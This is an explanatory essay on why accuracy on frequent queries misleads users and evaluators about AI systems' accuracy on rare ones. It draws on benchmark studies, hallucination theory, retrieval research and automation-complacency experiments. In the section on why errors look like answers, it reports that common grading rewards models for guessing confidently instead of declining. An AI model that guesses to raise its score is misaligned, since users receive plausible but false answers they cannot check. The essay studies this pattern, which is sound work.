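# How reliability on frequent queries misleads users and evaluators about rare ones

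## Rare queries and the average score

A small set of question types, the frequent or "head" queries, makes up most of what users ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A very large number of other types, the rare or "tail" queries, each come up seldom. AI systems are usually most accurate on head queries. Users judge a system mainly by its answers to these queries, and evaluators often do too, because they usually report a system's average accuracy over a whole set of questions. Both groups can therefore learn a good deal about a system's accuracy on head queries but very little about its accuracy on tail queries. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether they also form false beliefs about the tail.

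### Why a few questions make up most of the traffic

Some needs are common to nearly everyone, such as tomorrow's weather or a dinner recipe, while others, such as fixing a particular error on a particular printer, may belong to only one person. Web search gave researchers their first large records of this pattern. Downey, Dumais and Horvitz (2007) note in *Heads and Tails*, a study of about 10 million queries from more than 250,000 users, that queries follow a Zipf distribution. In the textbook form of that distribution, the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the tenth a tenth as often, and the thousandth a thousandth as often. Each rare item is negligible, but there are so many that together they make up a meaningful share of the total. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*, John Mueller of Google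 told an audience in New York that about 15% of each day's searches are new to the company, and that AI search has not changed the figure.

Requests to AI assistants are also unevenly distributed, though less sharply. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, sorts samples of conversations by work task. For November 2025, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. In a later edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that this share had fallen to 19% by February 2026, though the ten most common tasks made up 33% of the traffic that software developers send to the model directly.

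The text that language models learn from has the same shape. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that "China" appears 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times in the training text of OLMo-2, an open family of language models. Models have less to learn from on subjects that few people write about, which is the main reason to expect lower accuracy on obscure facts. But how often people write about a subject can differ from how often they ask about it. For example, many users may ask about this morning's news even though it is absent from the training text.

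How rare a query is also depends on when it is measured. Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common in Claude conversations on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and that requests for recipes run at 2.3 times their average rate at 6 p.m.

Whether a query is rare also depends on what one counts. When the searchers in *Heads and Tails* reworded a common query without having clicked on any result, the new wording was rare half of the time. Many rare queries are therefore unusual wordings of ordinary requests, so it makes more sense to count types of question than wordings. Users clicked on a result after 58.0% of common queries and 49.5% of rare ones, which Downey and colleagues took as a sign that search engines handled rare queries less well. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Relationship Between Searchers’ Queries and Information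 Goals* (2008), Downey, Dumais and colleagues found that searchers succeeded more often when the query and the page they wanted were about equally common. So part of the trouble with rare queries came from a mismatch in frequency between wording and goal.

### Rare, hard and high-stakes

A query's rarity is how seldom people ask it, its difficulty is how often whoever answers gets it wrong, and its stakes are how much harm a wrong answer does. A question can be hard for people and easy for a machine, or the reverse, so it helps to specify whose difficulty is meant. Human difficulty is the share of people who get the question wrong. Writers on AI tend to conflate rarity, difficulty and stakes, perhaps because the usual example, a patient with an unusual disease, combines all three.

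A rare question can be easy. Quite possibly nobody has typed "What is 4,817 plus 2?" this year, but any schoolchild can answer it. Rare inputs can be easy for language models too. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, using progressively rarer words. On yes-or-no questions about one kind of subject-verb agreement, where the rule is the same for every noun, accuracy was 95.8% with common words and 96.7% with the rarest. On questions about whether a verb can do without its object, which presumably require some knowledge of the particular verb, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 72.6%. These results depend partly on the scoring method. When the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, accuracy fell more on agreement (91.1% to 87.4%) than on the verb test (66.6% to 65.0%).

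Correcting errors in software, which is often hard, was the most frequent single task on Claude.ai in November 2025, at 6% of conversations. Some bugs take a programmer a minute to fix and others take days, and Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a human longer.

The harm a wrong answer can do doesn't depend on how common or how hard the question is. "How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?" is a common, easy question, but a wrong answer can kill. A wrong name for a village team's goalkeeper in 1931 matters to almost nobody, though the question is rare and hard. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, gives the case that worries people most, a system for reading medical images that has high overall accuracy but consistently misses a rare, aggressive cancer. An average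 that counts every answer once treats the missed cancer and the misnamed goalkeeper as equal errors. Weighting answers by frequency doesn't fix this, so someone has to decide how much each kind of error should count.

### Two models with one score

Suppose that 95% of queries are frequent and 5% are rare, and that two models answer them as follows.

| | Share of queries | Model A correct | Model B correct |
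|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent queries | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Rare queries | 5% | 60% | 40% |
| Traffic-weighted accuracy | | 96.1% | 96.05% |

Traffic-weighted accuracy is the share of correct answers when each type of question counts in proportion to how often people ask it:

$$\text{A: } 0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.961$$

$$\text{B: } 0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.9605$$

The gap between the averages is five answers in 10,000, too small for an ordinary test to distinguish from chance. Yet model B fails on 60% of rare queries and model A on 40%. Model A's 20-point lead on rare queries adds one point to its average (20 × 0.05), and model B's one-point lead on frequent queries adds 0.95 of a point, so the two leads nearly cancel. Rare queries can change model A's average by at most five points, from 93.1% if it gets them all wrong to 98.1% if it gets them all right.

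The average is still useful to a company that wants the fewest wrong answers overall. Such a company has no reason to prefer one model to the other, and it can correctly predict how many errors to expect from the 96% average. But the average doesn't show accuracy on rare queries. To measure that, an evaluator has to score each stratum (a group of questions, such as those in one frequency band) separately.

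The ranking also depends on the share of rare queries in the test. Model B leads when that share is below about 4.8%, and model A leads when it is higher. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which examines tests of methods for tracing what went wrong in an AI system, makes the same point about any two methods that lead on different groups of cases. Their ranking reverses at some weighting of the groups, and if the test's own mix is near that weighting, the ranking reflects how its makers assembled the test and is weak evidence of which method is better.

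Real data can be more extreme than the invented example. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) examined the diagnosis of rare diseases, which it divided into less rare and ultra-rare. On the less rare group, language models scored about 40% when every case counted equally but about 10% when every disease did, because a few famous diseases supplied many of the cases and most of the right answers. For a system that looks up diagnoses in a collection of documents, the weighting even determined whether the score fell or rose between the two groups. It fell from 31.4% on less rare diseases to 25.6% on ultra-rare ones when every case counted equally, a drop that could be due to chance, but rose from 12.7% to 23.3% when every disease did.

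### What a user sees

If a user asks model A 20 questions, each question has a 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 chance of being both rare and wrongly answered. The chance of getting through all 20 without such an error is 0.98 to the power 20, or 0.67, so about two users in three see no error on a rare question. (The 0.98 matches the model's 98% on frequent queries only by coincidence.) For model B, which does much worse on rare queries, 54% of users still see no such error. More than a third of users ask no rare question at all.

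This calculation wrongly assumes that all users ask the same mix of frequent and rare questions. A local historian whose questions are half rare has only about a 1% chance of asking model A 20 questions without an error on a rare one, and will quickly learn that the model is less reliable on them. The calculation also assumes that users recognize errors, which is doubtful for obscure subjects, where, as Badhe and colleagues point out, people turn to the model because they lack the knowledge to check it.

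The arithmetic of the average score does not establish that users overestimate accuracy on rare queries. A person who has never seen a chatbot fail on an obscure question may still expect it to, just as most people suspect that a well-informed friend knows less about medieval Bulgaria than about football. Testing whether users overestimate accuracy requires measuring, on the same questions, how often they expect the system to be right and how often it is.

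Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust differs from reliance, which is a behavior, because someone short of time may rely on a system they don't much trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See also describe functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust follows the capabilities of particular functions instead of the system as a whole, which matters a great deal for rare queries. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a 2026 paper on explainable AI, similarly emphasizes that trust should track capability under the conditions users actually meet, and that a high or low overall level of trust shows little by itself.

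A user who expects model A to be right 96% of the time on every kind of query is exactly right about its overall accuracy. But this user trusts the model two points too little on frequent queries, which hardly matters, and 36 points too much on rare ones. The user therefore lacks calibrated trust in the sense needed here, which is trust that matches the system's reliability on the task at hand.

### What a benchmark measures

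The other claim is that benchmark scores overstate accuracy on rare queries. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to score AI systems. Badhe and colleagues argue that well-known benchmarks are heavily weighted towards common knowledge because their makers take questions from human exams and Wikipedia-based trivia, sources that seldom cover local histories or niche technical specifications.

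A benchmark can also understate everyday accuracy. Its makers may well fill it with obscure questions because those separate strong systems from weak ones. If half the questions were rare, model A would score 79% and model B 69.5%, both far below their everyday accuracy. Whether a score is too high or too low depends on the target distribution, the mix of questions the evaluation is meant to represent. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proposes a way to measure the distance between a benchmark's mix and its target, but it sorts questions by difficulty, not frequency.

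Comparing difficulty across questions requires a scale, and psychologists who design exams have long had one. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed, gives each question a single number, its difficulty:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \text{logistic}(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

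A test-taker of ability 2 has a 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, chance of answering a question of difficulty 1 correctly. The chance falls to 27% for a question of difficulty 3, and it is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The formula doesn't include how often a question is asked, and a rare question may have any difficulty.

The formula assumes that each test-taker has a single ability that applies to every question, and that the order of difficulty is the same for everyone. The first assumption is plausible for language models. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that because these models all start by learning to predict internet text, a single ability may account for most of the differences in their scores. The second assumption is harder to defend when people and machines take the same test, because a question that is hard for one may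 be easy for the other.

Models A and B do not fit the formula. It assigns each model a single ability, and the abler model has a better chance of answering each question correctly, but model B does better on frequent queries and model A does better on rare ones. In this version of IRT, test-takers who answer the same questions and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate. On a test with the 95-to-5 mix, the two models would therefore receive almost the same estimate, and the 20-point difference on rare queries would appear only as a poor fit between the formula and the answers.

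## Questions about famous and obscure subjects

Real language models, like the imaginary models A and B, do worse on rare material. Most of the evidence comes from factual questions about people, places and creative works, because researchers can measure how well known each subject is and check each answer. Fame is only a stand-in for how often users ask about a subject, though users probably do ask more often about most well-known subjects than about obscure ones.

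### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the documents in a model's training text from which it could have learned the answer to each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough. When the researchers read one matched document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

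Several families of models answered trivia questions from memory. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents supported the answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues measured people's accuracy on a second set of questions. People were most accurate on those with the fewest supporting documents. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people had the relevant Wikipedia text and the models didn't. The researchers suggest that articles on obscure subjects are shorter and so easier to search for an answer.

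A retraining experiment gives better evidence. Researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text. They grouped questions by how many documents in the collection supported them and picked 100 from each group. They then deleted every document that supported those questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents, while both did about equally badly on questions that had lost only a few. The second model also had less training overall, which may account for some of the drop. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that the number of documents is merely correlated with accuracy.

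### PopQA

Most companies don't publish their training text, so Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, which anyone can look up. They took random facts of 16 kinds, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, from the public database Wikidata and used a template to turn each into a question. The resulting set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions, with a larger share about obscure subjects than in most earlier sets.

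The best of the ten models, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of PopQA correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. A much smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, got 15% of those 4,000 right. Larger models were clearly better on popular subjects, so among these models, the gap in accuracy between popular and obscure subjects grew with model size.

Popularity was far from a perfect predictor of accuracy. Its correlation with correct answers was at most about 0.4 for GPT-3 and closer to 0.1 for the smallest models. The effect of popularity also depended on the type of question. Accuracy on directors rose steadily with popularity, but accuracy on countries was high throughout, apparently because a model can often guess the country from a name, as with an obscure village whose name is unmistakably Polish.

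Page views are also an imperfect guide to what a model has read. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 subjects in the full training text of the open OLMo models. The rank correlation between mentions and page views averaged 0.76 over all the subjects but only 0.10 among the least-mentioned half. The study's design exaggerates this contrast. Choosing subjects from the two extremes raises the first correlation, and any correlation tends to shrink within a narrow range. Still, page views seem better at separating famous subjects from obscure ones than at ranking the obscure ones. If a study finds no trend within its lowest band, the reason may be that page views are too imprecise to show one.

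### Why models learn rare facts less well

A language model learns to predict the next word of its training text. After each batch, the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual words more probable. A fact that appears 10,000 times causes many adjustments in roughly the same direction, while a fact that appears once causes a single adjustment that later training on other text can undo. Badhe and colleagues call this a dilution of the training signal, in which a fact's influence on the parameters is, on average, proportional to its frequency.

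Training can also reduce the model's prediction errors on rare subjects without teaching it anything about them. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France. With no other information, the model can do reasonably well on average by predicting that the person was a peasant. But people usually ask about a particular person because that person was something else.

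Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained small models on Wikipedia and recorded which subjects came up at each step. During training, the models both learned and forgot frequent facts more than rare ones. They also learned a fact better when the text named its subject than when it used a phrase such as "the team". The trained models still did much better on frequent facts, correctly answering 66% of the PopQA questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the text, compared with 7.4% of PopQA overall.

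Some facts never appear in the training text at all, and there is a way to estimate how many. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only one of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%:

$$P(\text{next one is new}) \approx \frac{\text{number seen exactly once}}{\text{total number seen}} = \frac{200}{1{,}000}$$

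Of the 1,000 butterflies in the net, 200 are the only one of their species there. A butterfly taken out at random therefore has a 20% chance of belonging to a species not found among the other 999. The next butterfly caught is in much the same position, so its chance of belonging to a new species is also about 20%. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

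*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this estimate to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose that 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training text concern people whose birthday appears exactly once. Then about 20% of birthday questions, if they come from the same mix of people, will concern someone whose birthday never appeared. The model can only guess at these, and will be right about one time in 365. If it answers every question, it will get at least about 20% of them wrong, apart from small corrections.

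The facts seen once matter because they indicate how many facts are missing. A model with a perfect memory would get all the facts it had seen once right but would still face the 20% it had never seen, so the claim is not that models forget facts they have seen once. The unavoidable errors fall entirely on people whom the text rarely mentions. As Kalai and colleagues note, models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

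The minimum applies to a model that always answers, and one that sometimes replies "I don't know" can do better. The argument also covers only facts that a model can't infer from anything else, a condition that holds for birthdays but often not for countries. An earlier version, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), concerned calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur in text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that earlier result becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it. The theory explains why errors should concentrate on rare facts, but it doesn't give the number of errors a particular assistant will make.

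### Why the errors look like answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages them from declining to answer when they lack a fact. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right raises the expected score, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday. If two models have the same knowledge and only one guesses when unsure, that one will rank higher. Developers who train and choose models by such scores will end up with models that guess.

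Kalai and colleagues propose to announce a confidence threshold *t* with each question and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess is then worth

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) show how much guessing can vary between models with similar knowledge. They asked 25 models to describe random subjects from Wikidata and to include three particular facts about each. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave a description that broadly matched the subject 38.8% of the time. Llama declined to answer 31% of the time and gave a false description 30% of the time. Gemma declined only 2.5% of the time and gave a false description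 58.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as Llama.

Larger models differ just as widely. GPT-4.1 declined 0.3% of the questions, GPT-5 declined 10% and Claude Opus 4.1 declined 37%. Developers can evidently change how often a model guesses, but a model that declines often also declines some questions it could have answered.

A user who asks for an obscure composer's birthday and gets "I don't know" learns that the model lacks that information. If the model gives a plausible date instead, the user learns nothing about its reliability unless they check the date.

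### What newer models know

GPT-3 and BLOOM are long out of date. The most recent results by subject popularity are in *Beyond Questions*, by Giordano and Razniewski (2026). They told each model to list every fact it knew about a subject, rather than answer set questions, and to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject. They then compared the list with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that appear in the model's list.

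In June 2026 they ran this test on three models, with 200 subjects in each of three bands. They sorted the subjects into bands by the number of Wikidata statements about each one, another rough measure of fame.

| | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.4, recall | 34.0% | 34.0% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
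| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 35.4% | 36.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 9.2% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

DeepSeek V3.2 fits the expected pattern, with both measures about 11 or 12 points higher for the most famous subjects than for the least famous. Llama 4 Scout states so little about any subject that fame makes hardly any difference. GPT-5.4 states a larger share of the available facts about famous subjects, but its statements about obscure ones are, if anything, more accurate.

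One explanation is that when the subject is obscure, GPT-5.4 states only what it has learned well. The instructions allowed this, but a user who asks for one particular fact gives the model less room to be selective. The scoring may also contribute, because a statement counts as correct only if the sources support it, and 20 web pages cover much less of what is known about Napoleon than of what is known about a minor railway station. Some of GPT-5.4's "unsupported" statements about famous subjects are therefore probably true. In Giordano and Razniewski's main experiment, which covered 20 models, the sources contradicted only 7% of the statements and neither supported nor contradicted 44%.

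Recall, too, depends on more than what a model knows. When Giordano and Razniewski raised Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its recall rose from 17% to 31% and its precision fell from 71% to 54%, though its training was the same at both settings. It left 90 of 500 subjects blank at the lowest setting and 15 at the highest.

The lowest band also leaves out the most obscure subjects. To enter the sample, a subject needed a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata, which excludes most local shops and nearly all private individuals. As an extreme test, Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 subjects, such as the "Gulf of Varennes", for which the only right answer was an empty list. Llama 4 Scout stated facts about 91 of them and DeepSeek V3.2 about 43. GPT-5.4 did so for 22, so its good precision on little-known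 subjects evidently doesn't extend to the most obscure ones.

Models' knowledge of obscure subjects has improved a lot. Giordano and Razniewski tested nine OpenAI models on 200 random subjects, scoring them by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. The score rose from 0.19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.51 for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5 scored only 0.23, mostly because it stated so few facts. About 62% of the subjects in the pool belong to the least-known band and only 5% to the best-known, so a gain of this size can't have come from famous subjects alone.

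This is better progress than people expected from the early studies. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend in the BLOOM models and estimated that good accuracy on questions with few supporting documents would require about a quadrillion parameters, several thousand times as many as BLOOM-176B has. Their trend line varied only model size, but accuracy also depends heavily on other factors. In *Beyond Questions*, Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, did worse than a Gemma model with 12 billion.

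The gap exists, but its size in 2026 depends on the model and the metric. For GPT-5.4, it is about 13 points in recall, with no sign of a gap in precision among subjects that have a decent Wikipedia article. Newer models have overtaken all three in the table, and I expect their recall gap to be smaller, though these results can't establish that.

### Errors about famous subjects

Some errors are more common on famous subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model answering that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The training text links Obama and Chicago so often that the model can produce the city even when the question is about his birthplace. A model can't make this kind of mistake about a person who barely appears in its training text.

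Cheang and colleagues identified such errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the place in the model where the answer forms. If this greatly changed the model's predictions, the wrong answer had depended on something the model associated with that name. They did this for about 12,000 questions to LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, and sorted the subjects by Wikipedia page views. Such errors made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular.

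Counting errors of every kind, the model was still wrong more often about obscure subjects, missing 95% of questions about the least popular subjects and 48% about the most popular. But errors about famous subjects are harder to catch. Some detectors look for signs of error in a model's internal activity. Given one right and one wrong answer, such a detector picked out the wrong one 86% to 93% of the time when the model had no real association to draw on. When the error came from a strong association, it did so only 48% to 69% of the time, where 50% is chance. Training the model to decline also worked less well on errors from strong associations. The trained model declined only 33% of those questions, compared with 82% of the questions where it had no real association.

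How often users see each kind of error also depends on what they ask. If 95% of questions to LLaMA-3-8B concerned its most popular group of subjects and 5% its least popular, about nine in ten errors would concern popular subjects, simply because users would ask about them so much more. Users would be unlikely to overrate a model this weak. For model A in the earlier example, which is right on 98% of frequent queries, the errors split about evenly between frequent and rare queries. As a model gets better on common questions, a larger share of its remaining errors is on rare ones, and a typical user sees fewer errors overall.

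### Whether looking things up closes the gap

Many assistants now search for documents and pass them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval. In principle, this should help most with obscure subjects, since the answer no longer has to come from what the model learned in training.

In the PopQA experiments, Mallen and colleagues gave each model one Wikipedia paragraph selected by a search program called Contriever. With this help, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions. On popular subjects, though, retrieval sometimes made large models less accurate, because a misleading paragraph could lead a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. Using retrieval only for sufficiently obscure subjects worked best, raising accuracy by up to 10% and halving the cost of running GPT-3.

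Retrieval can't help if the search misses the right document. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) looked for "blind spots", subjects that a search program consistently fails to find even when they are relevant. They mixed the opening paragraph of a subject's Wikipedia article in with about 800 paragraphs and searched with a related subject. For example, a search for "Romanesque architecture" should turn up a particular Romanesque church. Contriever, which had worked so well on PopQA, placed the right paragraph in its top 50 only about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% for picking 50 paragraphs at random.

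The two results are compatible. A PopQA question includes its subject's name, so the search program can look for a match, while Taghavi and colleagues tested whether it could find a subject whose name isn't in the query. Users ask both kinds of question. They ask the second kind when, for example, they remember the plot of an obscure film but not its title.

Taghavi and colleagues could predict many of the blind spots from how the search program represents each subject. When they added background paragraphs from Wikipedia to documents that mentioned those subjects, average scores for search quality rose by 1.7 to 6.8 points out of 100 on three sets of tests. They didn't report whether blind spots are more common among obscure subjects. Their remedy needs a Wikipedia paragraph, which many obscure subjects don't have.

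A large gap between famous and obscure subjects can remain even with retrieval. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Salient Knowledge Pathways*, tested a system that searches a collection of text to help answer questions about pictures. It scored 74.3% on subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more than 10,000 views a month and 41.2% on those with fewer than 100, a gap of 33 points. A rival system had a gap of 31 points. I would put more weight on the direction of this result than on its size. The system uses a small, older language model, and the paper reports quite different overall scores for the same set of questions (37.4 in the main results and 56.3 in the appendix), apparently from different versions of the system. Questions about pictures also add a difficulty, because the system has to recognize the subject before it can look anything up.

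Mohammad and Bayazıt examined 1,200 of the system's failures. In 26% of them the collection contained nothing about the subject, in 12% it contained the right passage but the search missed it, and in 8% the search found the passage but the model answered wrongly. They then added about 140 million passages to the collection and let the system look up unfamiliar names in Google's database of facts. Its score rose from 44.9% to 52.7% on the less popular half of subjects and from 70.1% to 71.4% on the more popular half, which cut the gap from about 25 points to 19. An assistant that searches the live web has far more text to draw on and might do better still, but only on subjects that somebody has written about.

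## Operators monitoring automation that rarely fails

An error on an obscure subject is less likely to do harm if the user checks the answer. Pilots and plant operators faced this problem long before chatbots existed, because their automated systems also work nearly all the time and occasionally fail without warning. Psychologists call it automation complacency when people check an automated system less, typically after it has worked reliably. The term implies that the operator is at fault. NASA's system for classifying aircraft incidents defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may make people less vigilant, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Experiments have mostly measured how much people check, which doesn't show whether they should have checked more.

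### Constant and varying reliability

The best-known experiments are in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation on a personal computer, while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. Over four 30-minute sessions, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people and a share that alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions that the routine missed.

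*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, gives more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants. The routine monitored four gauges, and 16 times in every ten minutes the pointer on one of them drifted off center. If the routine detected the drift, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault in four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to see the drift and press a key before the gauge reset itself.

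In the constant condition, the routine caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for half of the participants and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. In the varying condition, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes, so average reliability was the same in both conditions. People with varying reliability were soon finding more than 80% of the faults that the routine missed. People with constant reliability found far fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in every ten-minute block except the first. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still found fewer faults than the other group. Both groups steered and managed fuel equally well, so the varying-reliability group had not neglected those tasks to watch the gauges.

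The level of reliability made no significant difference. Participants whose routine missed seven faults in every ten minutes were no better at finding them than participants whose routine missed two. This is some evidence against the idea that a run of successes dulls attention, because the first group saw failures too often to have such a run. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an attitude to a device when they first meet it and stop revising that attitude if the device behaves consistently. But the experiment had only about six people at each constant level, so it could easily have missed a real difference. In a later flight simulation with 120 people, Singh, Tiwari and Singh found that high constant reliability did increase complacency.

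The effect disappeared when participants only had to watch the gauges. The 1993 paper reports that they then detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, people monitoring for conflicts between aircraft also didn't show the expected drop in alertness when a computer helped them. So people seem to miss failures largely because they are attending to something else. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, also treats attention as central.

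### Systems that almost never fail

A routine that misses one fault in eight would be too unreliable for an airliner. The Navy report speculated that complacency might still matter at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, and *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested more realistic levels. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Realistic reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which also got worse as they gained experience with the system and when the displays took more mental effort to interpret.

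Bailey and Scerbo also measured how well people detected a single failure over three sessions. This is closer to real work, where an operator may go months without seeing a failure, than a simulation in which something goes wrong every minute or two. But the results are harder to interpret, because people are bad at spotting rare events even without automation, and failures of a highly reliable system are rare by definition. Poor detection may therefore come from trusting the system, from the difficulty of watching for rare events, or from both.

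In both of their studies, trust rose with reliability and monitoring declined. Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), on which the article seems to be based, also reports that operators who expressed more trust and confidence in automation, and used it more often, monitored worse overall. These correlations could arise because reliability increases trust and trust reduces checking, or because reliability affects the two separately. For example, people might trust the system more because it works and check it less because checking so rarely finds a problem.

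### Following wrong advice

Some automated aids give advice when a problem comes up, and the operator can check it before acting. Using one is closer to using a chatbot than watching gauges is. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an aid offered a diagnosis, which the students could test by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The researchers warned them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect and that they should always check its diagnosis.

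At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Some students had already seen it make 5 correct diagnoses, and others had seen 20. Half of the students had also seen it fail once, at the start.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure seen | 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice | 3 of 22 | 20.4% |
| One earlier failure seen | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 4.5% |

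Seeing one failure had a large effect, but the length of the run of successes had no significant effect. Among students who had never seen a failure, those with the longer run did slightly better, though the numbers are too small for that to mean much. Trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks when the aid kept working, but checking hardly changed. Students who had never seen a failure looked at 92.0% of the information they needed, compared with 97.4% for those who had, and neither figure fell significantly as the session went on.

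In these results, people seem to trust the automation from the start and keep trusting it until something goes wrong, rather than becoming a little less vigilant with each success. However, two hours may be too short for a slow decline to show, and the students knew they were in an experiment in which they were supposed to check.

Checking also didn't always help. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. Reichenbach and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with the same simulation, between 20% and 75% of participants followed the aid when it was first wrong, and up to half of those had looked at everything they needed to check it. Counting how often users click on a source may therefore overstate how much they verify.

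### Failures that people see

Once people notice failures, they can trust a system too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people often underestimate the reliability of automation that makes mistakes. In a simulated warehouse, for example, researchers told participants that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for all of them. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, and those told 90% estimated it most accurately. One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so they give each error too much weight.

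Zhang and colleagues draw on two experiments in which people looked for a target with the help of an automated aid. For some participants, the aid made mistakes only on difficult trials. For others, it made mistakes on trials that people found easy, either as well or exclusively. Participants who saw mistakes on easy trials trusted the aid less and overruled it more often on difficult trials, where it could have helped them, and they performed worse overall. Missed targets and false alarms had similar effects. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern with generative AI.

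Operators are more likely to notice an aid's mistake on an easy question than on a hard one, because they know the right answer. They may also conclude that the aid is generally incompetent, assuming that anyone who fails an easy question will fail a hard one. That assumption holds fairly well for people but is less reliable for machines.

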